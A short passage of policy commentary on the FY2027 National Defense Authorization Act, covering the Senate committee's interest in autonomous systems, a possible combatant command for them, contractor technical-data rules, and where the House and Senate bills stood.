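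The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary also shows how much the senators want autonomous systems. The bill would permit a new combatant command for these systems. It would also make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, which might help the Pentagon maintain or replace what it buys.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may make lawmakers more willing than usual to impose conditions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.
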